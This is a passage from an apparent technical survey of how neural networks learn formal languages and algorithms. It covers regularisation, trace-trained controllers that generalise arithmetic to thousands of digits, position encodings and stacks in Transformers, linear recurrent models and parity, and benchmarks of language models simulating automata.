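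The table gives the lowest value of each objective near each of the two networks. Lower is better, and both penalties have a coefficient of 0.1.

| Objective | Exact LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy and L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy and L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy does not distinguish the networks, because both are right on the training strings. The L1 and L2 penalties are much lower for the leaky one, since an exact counter needs its gates fully open and the hand-built LSTM uses weights of 127 and more to open them. Smaller weights would also work, because in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid already rounds to 1 at an input of about 17.5. Shrinking the weights to match would cut the L2 value to roughly 700, still far above the leaky network's 42, so the ranking doesn't depend on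 the choice of 127. Lan and colleagues could examine only a small part of the weight space and acknowledge that a better exact network may lie elsewhere.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from networks that were already perfect. Gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty moved them away from the exact solution on $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and Dyck-1, and their test loss rose. The networks drifted in the same way under a genetic search. On Dyck-1, test loss ended 15.1% above the optimum with no penalty, 10.7% with L2, 7.5% with L1 and 0.1% with a description-length penalty. When the search could change only the weights, the first three figures fell to 1.1–1.3%, so most of the excess loss came from added units and connections.

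Description length does not always select the exact network either. On Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues started the search from a perfect stack network that took 579 bits to encode, and it ended with one that took 327 bits and had a test loss 2% above the optimum. The exact network was 252 bits larger and encoded the training strings in only 9 fewer bits, so dropping it reduced the total description length. If the saving per string stayed the same, about 30 times as much data would make up for the exact network's extra size. This fits the 2021 result, where the hand-built stack did have the shorter total description length on a much larger training set.

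### Labels for calls and returns

A trainer can also show the network the steps to the answer. Reed and de Freitas did this in 2015 with Neural Programmer-Interpreters, which Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) describe in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. An LSTM acts as an interpreter for a library of subprograms. At each step it receives a view of its surroundings, the current subprogram and its arguments, then chooses which subprogram to call next and whether to return. Each call starts with a fresh hidden state, and returning restores the caller's hidden state. The training traces label every call and return.

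In 2017 Cai, Shin and Song made the subprograms recursive. In decimal addition, a subprogram can add one column and then call itself on the next column to the left. The hidden state resets at each call, so a call in the thousandth column is no different from one in the first. A column contains two symbols, each a digit or a blank, and possibly a carry, so there are at most $11 \times 11 \times 2 = 242$ cases. If the program handles all of them correctly, it is correct at every length. Papazov and colleagues report that the addition network, trained on 200 traces of numbers with at most three digits, worked on 5,000-digit numbers, and that Cai and colleagues proved it and several sorting programs correct on all inputs.

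However, the recursion is part of the training data, so someone has to divide the algorithm into subprograms, decide where each one calls itself, and mark every call and return.

### Watching an expert's moves

Papazov and colleagues ask how much a network can learn from less supervision, when it is trained only on an expert's visible behaviour. Their network works on an unbounded grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. The expert is a hand-designed finite-state machine. A training trace lists the symbols the expert read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal states.

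The expert for binary addition moves the digits of the second number across one at a time and adds each to the first number. It uses a marker in the row below to keep its place. For 10+11 (2 + 3 in decimal), the grid changes as follows.

| Stage | Top row | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10+11 | Under the 0 |
| Last digit carried across and added | 11+1 | Under the first 1 |
| Next digit carried across and added | 101+ | One column further left |
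| Cleaned up | 101 | Erased |

The expert gets back by moving left until it reads the written marker, so it never has to count its steps. The Tape-RNN needed a built-in jump of the right length to do this. The expert's writes and moves are also exact, so the contents of the grid do not blur.

The controller, called a Differentiable Finite-State Transducer, is simpler than an ordinary RNN. It has three matrices, $A_x$, $B_x$ and $C_x$, for each symbol $x$ that it can read. On reading $x$, it updates its hidden state to

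$$h_t = A_x\,h_{t-1}.$$

The product of $B_x$ with the old hidden state scores the symbols it could write, and the product with $C_x$ scores the moves. The controller takes the highest of each. There is no squashing function. A hidden state with $d$ numbers can represent any machine with $d$ states, with a 1 in the place of the current state and 0 elsewhere. To track whether the number of *b*s is even, for instance, let $h$ be (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd, and take

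$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading *a* leaves the state alone, and reading *b* swaps it.

Training compares the scores with the expert's next write and next move at every step. At test time a controller passes only if it matches the expert on every action, including the final stop. The test set contained ten random pairs of numbers at each length tested, plus every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999…9 + 111…1. The repeated digits matter because they produce the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed.

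### From three digits to five thousand

The table gives the runs reported for each task. The caps, 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, are the greatest lengths tested.

| Task | States in the expert | Weights | Training traces | Digits per number in training | Digits reached | Runs that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 891 | 25 | 1–3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
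| Decimal addition | 19 | 8,227 | 250 | 1–3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 5,280 | 100 | 1–5 | 1,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 162,108 | 10,000 | 1–5 | 1,000 | 2 of 9 |

The expert takes 50,070,010 steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers whose digits are all 9, and the controller matched it at every step. The tests gave the controller the symbols the expert had read, but a controller that matches every action would read the same symbols on its own, apart from possible differences in rounding.

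The nine runs for each task started from the same weights but differed in training length and learning-rate schedule, so this search served the same purpose as random restarts did for stack networks. All nine binary addition runs reached 5,000 digits on random pairs, but four failed at that length on repeated digits. More training did not always help. One run could add random 5,000-digit numbers after 200,000 updates, only 1,258-digit numbers after 300,000, and 5,000-digit numbers on every test after 400,000.

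A version whose matrix columns are probabilities reached the caps in five of nine runs on each binary arithmetic task. It could not fit even very small training sets for decimal arithmetic, because the probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1 and the gradients vanished.

Papazov and colleagues also trained a plain RNN and a GRU on the same binary traces, with 32 units for addition and 64 for multiplication. All four networks reached the caps, which shows that the result does not depend on the new controller. The runs cannot be used to rank the architectures because they were selected and had different seeds and settings.

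The plain RNN's success is less surprising because, as the controller, it only has to turn a sequence of symbols into a sequence of actions, which a finite-state machine can do. Delétang and colleagues' RNNs solved all four of their regular tasks, which also need only a finite-state machine. The trace therefore turns arithmetic into a task at the lowest level of the hierarchy, with the grid supplying the memory. Zaremba and Sutskever's controller also had tapes, but it learned its moves from rewards for correct outputs and failed at long addition in base 3. The settings differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that learning when to move was the harder part.

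### A controller that runs other machines

The same method produced a controller that can run any Turing machine with the symbols 0, 1 and blank. The grid holds a table of the machine's rules with its input underneath. At each simulated step, the controller finds the rule for the current state and symbol, carries it out on the tape, and looks up the next state. The same controller can run a different machine if the table is changed, without any change to its weights.

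Three added bookmarks make this easier, because the controller can place them on any cell and jump back to them later. One marks the simulated head, one the current state's rules and one the rule that the controller is reading. The controller sets their positions, so the distance of a jump is not fixed by the length of the input, whereas the Tape-RNN's is.

A controller with 4,335 weights learned from 75 traces of five machines, on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five machines and five new ones, including one that copies a string and one that reverses it, on inputs of 500 symbols. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps. Two of the original five machines come in versions with different numbers of states, and the controller also ran much larger versions than it had trained on. All three ordinary controllers trained for 500,000 updates passed every test. With half as many updates,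 they passed eight or nine of the ten.

### Proofs about the extracted machines

In general, no finite test can establish whether a learned controller matches its expert. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two grid machines and return a length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement at every length. Given any program, one can build two grid machines that simulate it for as many steps as the input has symbols. Their last actions differ if the program halts within that time, and otherwise they behave identically. They therefore agree on all inputs exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that returned such a length would make it possible to decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

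The researchers therefore extracted discrete machines from the controllers and proved those machines correct. One method runs the controller on sample inputs, groups hidden states that lie close together, and merges groups until each pair of group and symbol leads to only one next group. If two hidden states in a group produce different actions, the method starts again with a smaller distance for grouping. The other method, used on the version with probabilities, continues training with a penalty that pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, then takes the largest entry in each column.

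The first extraction method gave machines that had more states than the experts, with 22 against 11 for binary addition and 44 against 15 for the universal controller. Each proof matches the extracted states with phases of the expert's work, such as moving left while holding a 1. A program checks that every possible step from matched states gives the same action and leads to matched states, and induction extends this to runs of any length. For one universal machine, that took 160 checks. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the eight proofs, and the researchers verified them. The proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of every Turing machine over 0, 1 and blank on any non-empty input.

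These machines, like the automata that Sun and colleagues extracted from their stack network in 1993, are separate from the networks they came from. Papazov and colleagues can apply their proofs to the networks only by assuming that no further input would change the extracted machine, or that the hidden state always stays close to the exact one. They tested both assumptions on samples. For binary multiplication, the extracted machine stopped changing after 42 of 100 sample runs.

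### Wrong rules that fit every trace

A controller can match the training traces without learning the right rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a machine for binary addition that copies the expert, except that it counts the digits of the first number and stops if it reaches a fourth. It reads, writes and moves exactly as the expert does on all 196 pairs of numbers with at most three digits, but on 1111+1 it stops at the fourth step and leaves the sum unfinished. A similar machine for multiplication stops at the sixth digit. The addition machine has 14 states to the expert's 11, and the multiplication machine has 38 to the expert's 32.

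Training could have found these rules, because the hidden states in the version with probabilities were large enough for either wrong machine: 22 and 33 numbers for addition, and 64 and 96 for multiplication. But on each task, five of the six runs at these sizes reached the cap. Papazov and colleagues conclude that gradient descent, with these controllers and starting weights, tends towards rules that continue to work, but leave the reason open.

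The starting weights partly explain this. In the ordinary version, each matrix $A_x$ begins as the identity, so reading a digit at first leaves the hidden state unchanged. In the version with probabilities, the matrices begin far from the identity, but the hidden state begins with the same value in every place, and the matrices keep it that way. The expert also stays in one state while it scans the first number. To count the digits, a controller would have to learn to tell the first, second and third apart, and training on short traces does not reward this. The starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain RNN that learned addition started from random recurrent weights and also reached the cap.

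The controllers that failed may have learned a wrong rule of this kind or drifted. The researchers did not identify the cause. He and Wu's theorem on positions and matches does not rule out a wrong rule either, since a controller with spare states can count up to a length that training never reaches.

### What a trace costs

Training on an expert's traces requires someone to have already worked out the algorithm as a step-by-step machine. The controller learns to copy the expert's steps, so it runs at the expert's speed. The addition expert moves back and forth once for each digit, so its running time grows with the square of the length, although a machine that received the digits in pairs could add them in one pass. The Neural GPU had to find its own method for multiplication from answers alone. It used about 200,000 examples, while the binary multiplication controller used 100 traces, but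 these counts are not directly comparable because each trace labels every step of a long calculation.

The traces must also show the expert in every situation that matters. If the expert never uses some rule in the training examples, they contain no evidence of that rule. Papazov and Flammarion prove that, in the worst case, the size of the trace set needed to identify the expert cannot be bounded by a polynomial in the number of the expert's states. The three-digit sums were evidently enough for addition, but the theorem means that similarly small sets of traces may not be enough for other algorithms.

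How often a rule appears in the data is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn, as Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They trained networks on strings from random finite automata. Automata that seldom use a particular rule also tend to differ in other ways that affect the results, such as the length of their strings. When the researchers fixed the number of times a rule occurred without altering the choice of automaton, the relation between frequency and learning changed, and in one set of experiments it reversed. The 10,000 traces for decimal multiplication and the 25 for binary addition are therefore weak evidence of how much data each algorithm needs, since the experiments also differ in number of symbols, controller size and training length.

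## Transformers, linear recurrent models and language models on the same tasks

Most current language models are Transformers, which have neither a recurrent controller nor a stack. They keep one vector for every input symbol. This gives them far more memory than an LSTM, yet the Transformers that Delétang and colleagues tested solved only two of the fifteen tasks. Researchers have since changed how the network labels positions, added stacks, replaced attention with a new kind of recurrent memory, and let models write out their intermediate steps as text.

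### Attention as a read-only memory

In each layer of a Transformer, every position $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and every position $i$ has a query $q_i$. The layer's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

Attention in a transformer is similar to the Neural Turing Machine's search by content. The transformer's memory has one cell per symbol, so it grows with the input, but no head can write to it. Each layer reads the whole list of vectors and produces a new list of the same length, and the number of layers does not depend on the input.

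The formula does not depend on the order of the symbols, so designers add a position code to the vectors or to the attention scores. The original Transformer uses sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths. If the training inputs have at most 40 symbols, a component equal to $\sin(p/1000)$ at position $p$ never exceeds 0.04 during training, but at position 500 it is 0.48, about twelve times as large.

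Codes for the distance between two positions have the same problem. To reverse a string of $n$ symbols, a model must copy the symbol at position $n-k+1$ to the $k$-th blank after the input, at position $n+k$, which is $2k-1$ places later. The largest distance is 79 for strings of up to 40 symbols and 999 for strings of 500.

Delétang and colleagues trained a Transformer on reversal, reduced its first-layer activations to two dimensions and plotted them by string length. Strings of 40 and 50 symbols gave similar activations, while strings of 150 gave completely different ones. The recurrent networks avoid this shift because their controllers receive only the current symbol and a local reading of the memory.

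The plot supports the explanation but does not show the length at which accuracy falls. He and Wu trained Transformers with rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. One model reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50, where the activations in the plot still looked normal.

Long inputs also dilute attention, just as a larger memory dilutes the Neural Turing Machine's search. If one cell has a score of 6 and all others have 0, that cell gets a weight of 0.91 among 40 cells but only 0.45 among 500. A better position code does not remove this second cause of failure.

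### Random positions

A simple fix is to train the network on short strings with large position values. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues draw a random set of numbers between 1 and 2,048 at each training step, sort them and use them as the positions. A string of four symbols might get positions 137, 602, 1,190 and 1,871. These positions preserve the order of the symbols but not the exact distances between them.

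They applied this to five existing codes and repeated the benchmark with the same training and test lengths. The table gives the best of 30 runs for the best code of each type, as a percentage of symbols.

| Task | Best ordinary code | Best randomised code |
|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 96.4 | 100 |
| Parity Check | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Cycle Navigation | 61.9 | 73.6 |
| Stack Manipulation | 57.5 | 77.9 |
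| Reverse String | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Modular Arithmetic, with brackets | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Duplicate String | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Missing Duplicate | 56.5 | 100 |
| Odds First | 52.8 | 69.3 |
| Binary Addition | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Bucket Sort | 91.9 | 100 |

Average accuracy over all fifteen tasks rose by 12 percentage points, and the number of tasks at 90% or more rose from two to four. The gain on Missing Duplicate probably did not come from the parity shortcut, since the same networks could not learn Parity Check. Random positions also sped up training on Missing Duplicate, where a network using them passed 90% about 35 times sooner than one with ordinary positions trained on strings of up to 500 symbols.

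He and Wu report that the best published LSTMs and Transformers reach 75.1% on duplication, 69.3% on Odds First and 64.5% on Binary Addition. All three figures come from the best runs of one network type in Ruoss and colleagues' experiment, a Transformer with relative positional encodings and randomized positions. A network would also score about 75% on duplication if it duplicated every string of up to 106 symbols, got 212 output symbols right on each longer string and guessed the rest.

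Delétang and colleagues' Transformer scored 100% on duplication, above the 75.1%, when it received its own previous output, a different format that He and Wu's table leaves out. Zheng, Gao and colleagues tested a later position code on the same set of tasks in *DAPE* (2024). Many codes lower the attention score by an amount that grows with distance. Theirs passes the score and this adjustment through a small neural network, so that a strong match in content can outweigh distance. On ordinary text, a model with this code trained on sequences of 128 tokens predicted better at length 8,192 than models with fixed codes did.

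The main limitation of random positions is that the designer must know the longest test length in advance. Positions beyond 2,048 would again be unseen in training, and if the range is much too wide, training covers too little of it. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw continuous values instead of whole numbers and report better results on unseen lengths. Another approach is a periodic position code. According to He and Wu, Guo and colleagues built a Transformer in 2026 whose position code consists of rotations with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. It copies strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of the four periods. The range of He and Wu's own machine is likewise the product of its ring sizes.

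### Stacks inside Transformers

In 2024 DuSell and Chiang, and separately Li and colleagues, replaced the attention in a Transformer layer with a differentiable stack, a design called stack attention. The layer pushes and pops as it moves along the string, and uses the stack reading instead of the weighted average.

*STACKTRANS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves attention unchanged and adds a stack of hidden states between layers. It updates the stack with the same mixture of push, pop and no-op as the Stack-RNN, but it reads a weighted average of all the cells, because reading only the top cell made training unstable. The weights are learned for each depth in the stack, so the network can learn, for example, to read mostly from the top two cells. Several small stacks run in parallel, each holding a compressed part of the hidden state.

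The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The scores for stack attention are DuSell and Chiang's, as Zhang and colleagues quote them.

| Task | Transformer | Stack attention | StackTrans | Stack-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check | 50 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | 20 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Stack Manipulation | 53 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| Reverse String | 55 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Modular Arithmetic, with brackets | 30 | 30 | 60 | 42 |
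| Missing Duplicate | 53 | – | 100 | 67 |
| Odds First | 51 | – | 53 | 55 |
| Binary Addition | 48 | – | 48 | 51 |

Stacks helped where one would expect. Accuracy stayed near chance on Odds First and Binary Addition, which require returning to the start of a stored string. Missing Duplicate fits this pattern because it has a parity shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' Stack-RNN scored well below the best Stack-RNNs of Delétang and colleagues. StackTrans looks better than the older networks when compared with this weaker baseline, but it is well behind the best older networks on bracketed arithmetic.

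It is also doubtful that StackTrans works as a classical stack. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (Salishev, 2026) points out that its stack has a fixed size and discards whatever overflows. To keep training parallel, the stack also operates across the layers of a single token, not along the string. Either restriction limits the stack to finitely many possible contents. If the networks in the table had this form, they could not have reversed strings by pushing every symbol and then popping them all, so something else must explain their perfect score at the tested lengths. The design did help on ordinary text, where a StackTrans model with 360 million parameters matched or beat several models two to three times its size.

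### Linear recurrent models and parity

Attention becomes expensive on long inputs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Linear recurrent models, also called state-space models, return to a state of fixed size. Their update is linear in the old state, which lets a computer process a whole training string in parallel. In the simplest designs each number in the state has its own update,

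$$h_t = \alpha(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + c(x_t),$$

where $\alpha$ and $c$ depend on the current symbol. Models of this kind are called diagonal, because a matrix that updates each number separately has entries only on its diagonal. Mamba, a widely used one, computes $\alpha$ with an exponential, so it is always positive.

Parity is hard for such a model. Feed it a string of *b*s only. Then $\alpha$ and $c$ stay the same, and

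$$h_{t+1} - h_t = \alpha\,(h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, each change in $h$ has the same sign as the one before, so $h$ only rises or only falls. An output that depends on which side of some fixed thresholds $h$ lies can then switch only finitely often, but parity must switch at every *b*. With $\alpha = -1$ and $c = 0$ on each *b*, the state alternates between 1 and −1, so a diagonal recurrence can track parity if $\alpha$ may be negative.

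Some later models let the numbers in the state mix. DeltaNet multiplies the state by the matrix

$$I - \beta\,kk^\top,$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves the rest alone, so its eigenvalues are 1 and $1-\beta$. In the usual version $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Take $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and a state of two numbers:

$$\beta = 1: \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = 2: \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

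With $\beta = 1$ the two numbers become equal and the information about which was which is lost, but with $\beta = 2$ they swap places, as parity requires. In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues proposed extending the range of $\beta$ to 2 so that eigenvalues can reach −1, and proved that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity. DeltaProduct multiplies several such matrices together. Multiplying two reflections gives a rotation, and a rotation by 72 degrees is one step around the five-position ring of Cycle Navigation.

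*Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on strings from artificial grammars with distracting symbols mixed in. Mixing between the numbers in the state made no difference to how well the models ignored distractors, but was critical for generalisation. Attention still did best on tasks that needed a large memory, because its memory grows with the input. DeltaProduct runs at about half the speed when it uses four matrices per step.

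A more radical change is to stop reading from left to right. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) trains an operator that merges two neighbouring vectors into one. The network merges all neighbouring pairs at once, then merges the results, until one vector is left. A string of 40 symbols takes six rounds and a string of 500 takes nine, with the same weights in every round. For parity, the operator only has to add the parities of two halves. The method works if the grouping makes no difference, that is, if $(x \circ y) \circ z = x \circ (y \circ z)$. Pert and colleagues therefore build the operator around a sum, which has this property, and initialize its weights so that it starts close to a plain sum.

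They used the same training and test lengths as Delétang and colleagues. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three runs on five of their 21 regular tasks. The Transformer uses rotary position encodings with random positions.

| Task | RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 77.4 | 100 | 52.2 | 91.5 | 100 |
| Parity Check | 100 | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 100 |
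| Cycle Navigation | 100 | 60.3 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Modular Arithmetic (Simple) | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 31.4 | 100 |
| Dyck-1, at most 12 deep | 92.7 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 98.7 | 96.0 |

The log-depth unit scored 100% on 18 tasks. On the other three, which were Dyck-1 with nesting limited to 6, 8 or 12 levels, training on longer strings raised accuracy to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues conclude that the shorter strings contained too few of the combinations the operator must handle. Because the final vector has a fixed size, the method suits tasks that need only a finite number of states. Nested list expressions need more, and on these it lost accuracy on longer inputs, as did every other network tested.

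### Four levels within the regular languages

Parity and Even Pairs are both regular languages in the Chomsky hierarchy, but Transformers solve Even Pairs and fail on parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides the regular languages into four levels, using Krohn and Rhodes's theorem on breaking finite-state machines into simple parts. Each level corresponds to a way of updating variables in a program.

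| Level | Update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | Replace its value with a new constant | x = 2 |
| Soluble | Compute the new value from the old one | x = x + 5, modulo some number |
| General finite | Exchange variables | x, y = y, x |

Parity is x = x + 1 modulo 2, so it belongs to the third level. This accounts for the Transformer's results on the four regular tasks. It solved Even Pairs, which depends only on the first and last symbols, and failed the three that require counting modulo 2 or 5.

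Transformers do better in theory than this record suggests. An idealised Transformer can solve every problem on the third level if its precision grows with the logarithm of the input length and its attention averages exactly over the best-matching positions. With fixed precision and ordinary attention, a Transformer is limited to the first level or somewhat more, depending on how it rounds. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can solve all four levels at fixed precision.

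StateBench, the benchmark in the same paper, tests this with sequences of 8 to 64,000 updates. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on up to 256 updates. Transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths. Those with rotary position encodings worked up to about ten times the training length, while those without position encodings failed as soon as sequences exceeded it. Transformers did not fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNets were perfect on the first three levels up to 64,000 updates. They learned the fourth level at the training lengths, but only the version with negative eigenvalues worked on longer sequences, up to about ten times the training length.

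Surprisingly, Gated DeltaNets without negative eigenvalues also solved the third level. Grazzi and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the paper constructs a network that uses rounding errors to compute parity without negative eigenvalues. Training may not find such a solution. Pert and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet stayed near chance on Parity Check, but it was over a thousand times smaller and trained on strings of at most 40 symbols.

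### Text and tools as a tape

A Transformer that receives its own output as input can use that output as writable memory. To find the parity of 1101, it can write the remaining input and the result so far at every step: 1101 even, 101 odd, 01 even, 1 even, odd. Each step copies the previous one with a small change at the front. Hou and colleagues call this kind of transcript, in which each step records the state of a simulated tape, a Turing Program. The network never has to find the 300th symbol by its position in the original string, but it must copy reliably, and the transcript for a 500-symbol input contains about 125,000 symbols.

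Salishev studies models that see only a fixed number of recent blocks of text, as in systems that limit context to save cost. If such a model can only add text, it is a finite automaton, however long the transcript gets, because old text never returns to view. The same holds for any fixed number of such models that pass visible text to one another. If the model can also delete its newest block and bring back the one before, the transcript works as a stack, and the model can recognise all deterministic context-free languages. Two such transcripts are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The result does not cover models whose visible context keeps growing.

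Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, prove that a tool with finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies adds no new kind of computation. For example, a controller with 100 states and a tool that stores one bit, the parity of the input, behaves exactly like a controller with 200 states and no tool. But with an unbounded tape and commands to read, write and move one cell, a fixed controller can run any Turing machine. Comparing two strings of $n$ bits takes at least $2^n$ states without tools, while a single small controller with a tape can do it for every $n$.

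This theorem concerns exact controllers and sets no limit on the number of steps. It does not establish whether training would find such controllers. Training did find them in the work of Papazov and colleagues, whose controllers learned arithmetic on an unbounded grid from an expert's traces.

### Language models as automata

Large language models can write out their steps in text, so experimenters can give them the rules of an automaton and an input. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, a set of 115 such tasks. In one, the model receives the rules of a machine that checks palindromes and must run it on *abba*, then report the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of two kinds the machine made. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

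The tests covered 12 models from 2024 and 2025, which are now well behind the best current models. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for four of them.

| Level | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Deterministic context-free | 20.7 | 6.9 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Nondeterministic context-free | 28.6 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 19.0 |
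| Context-sensitive | 25.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| Recursively enumerable | 21.7 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| All tasks | 27.8 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 23.5 |

Dong and colleagues report that scores fall steadily at higher levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, with a sharp drop between context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Sonnet 4 fits this description, but the best model, o3, does not. Excluding the top level, o3 scored lowest on deterministic context-free tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on context-sensitive tasks than on either kind of context-free task. Each level has fewer than 30 tasks, so one more correct answer raises a score by at least three points. When the parts of each task were scored separately, o3 got 56% of them right.

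Accuracy also fell as the input strings grew longer, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Some models repeated the same failed steps. On average, o3 took between 21 and 77 seconds, depending on the level, while an ordinary program solved the same tasks in under a thousandth of a second.

Newer models have the same trouble on much longer inputs. StateBench tests whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can give the final values of variables after a long series of updates. All four did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, where each new value depends on earlier ones, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

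Smaller open models failed much sooner. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, one a plain Transformer and one that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, reached about 90% on the second level. On the fourth they were at chance at every length, although networks 25 times smaller had learned that level when trained on it alone. The Olmo models also did much worse when the same updates were written as changes to spreadsheet cells than when they were in the format of RULER, an existing test of long-context memory.

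All four levels need only a finite automaton once the number of variables is fixed, and a few lines of code solve them at any length. The hard part is carrying out one small update thousands of times without a mistake. Real programs often require this. A sample of short Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark included a large group in which changing a variable at almost any step could alter the final result.
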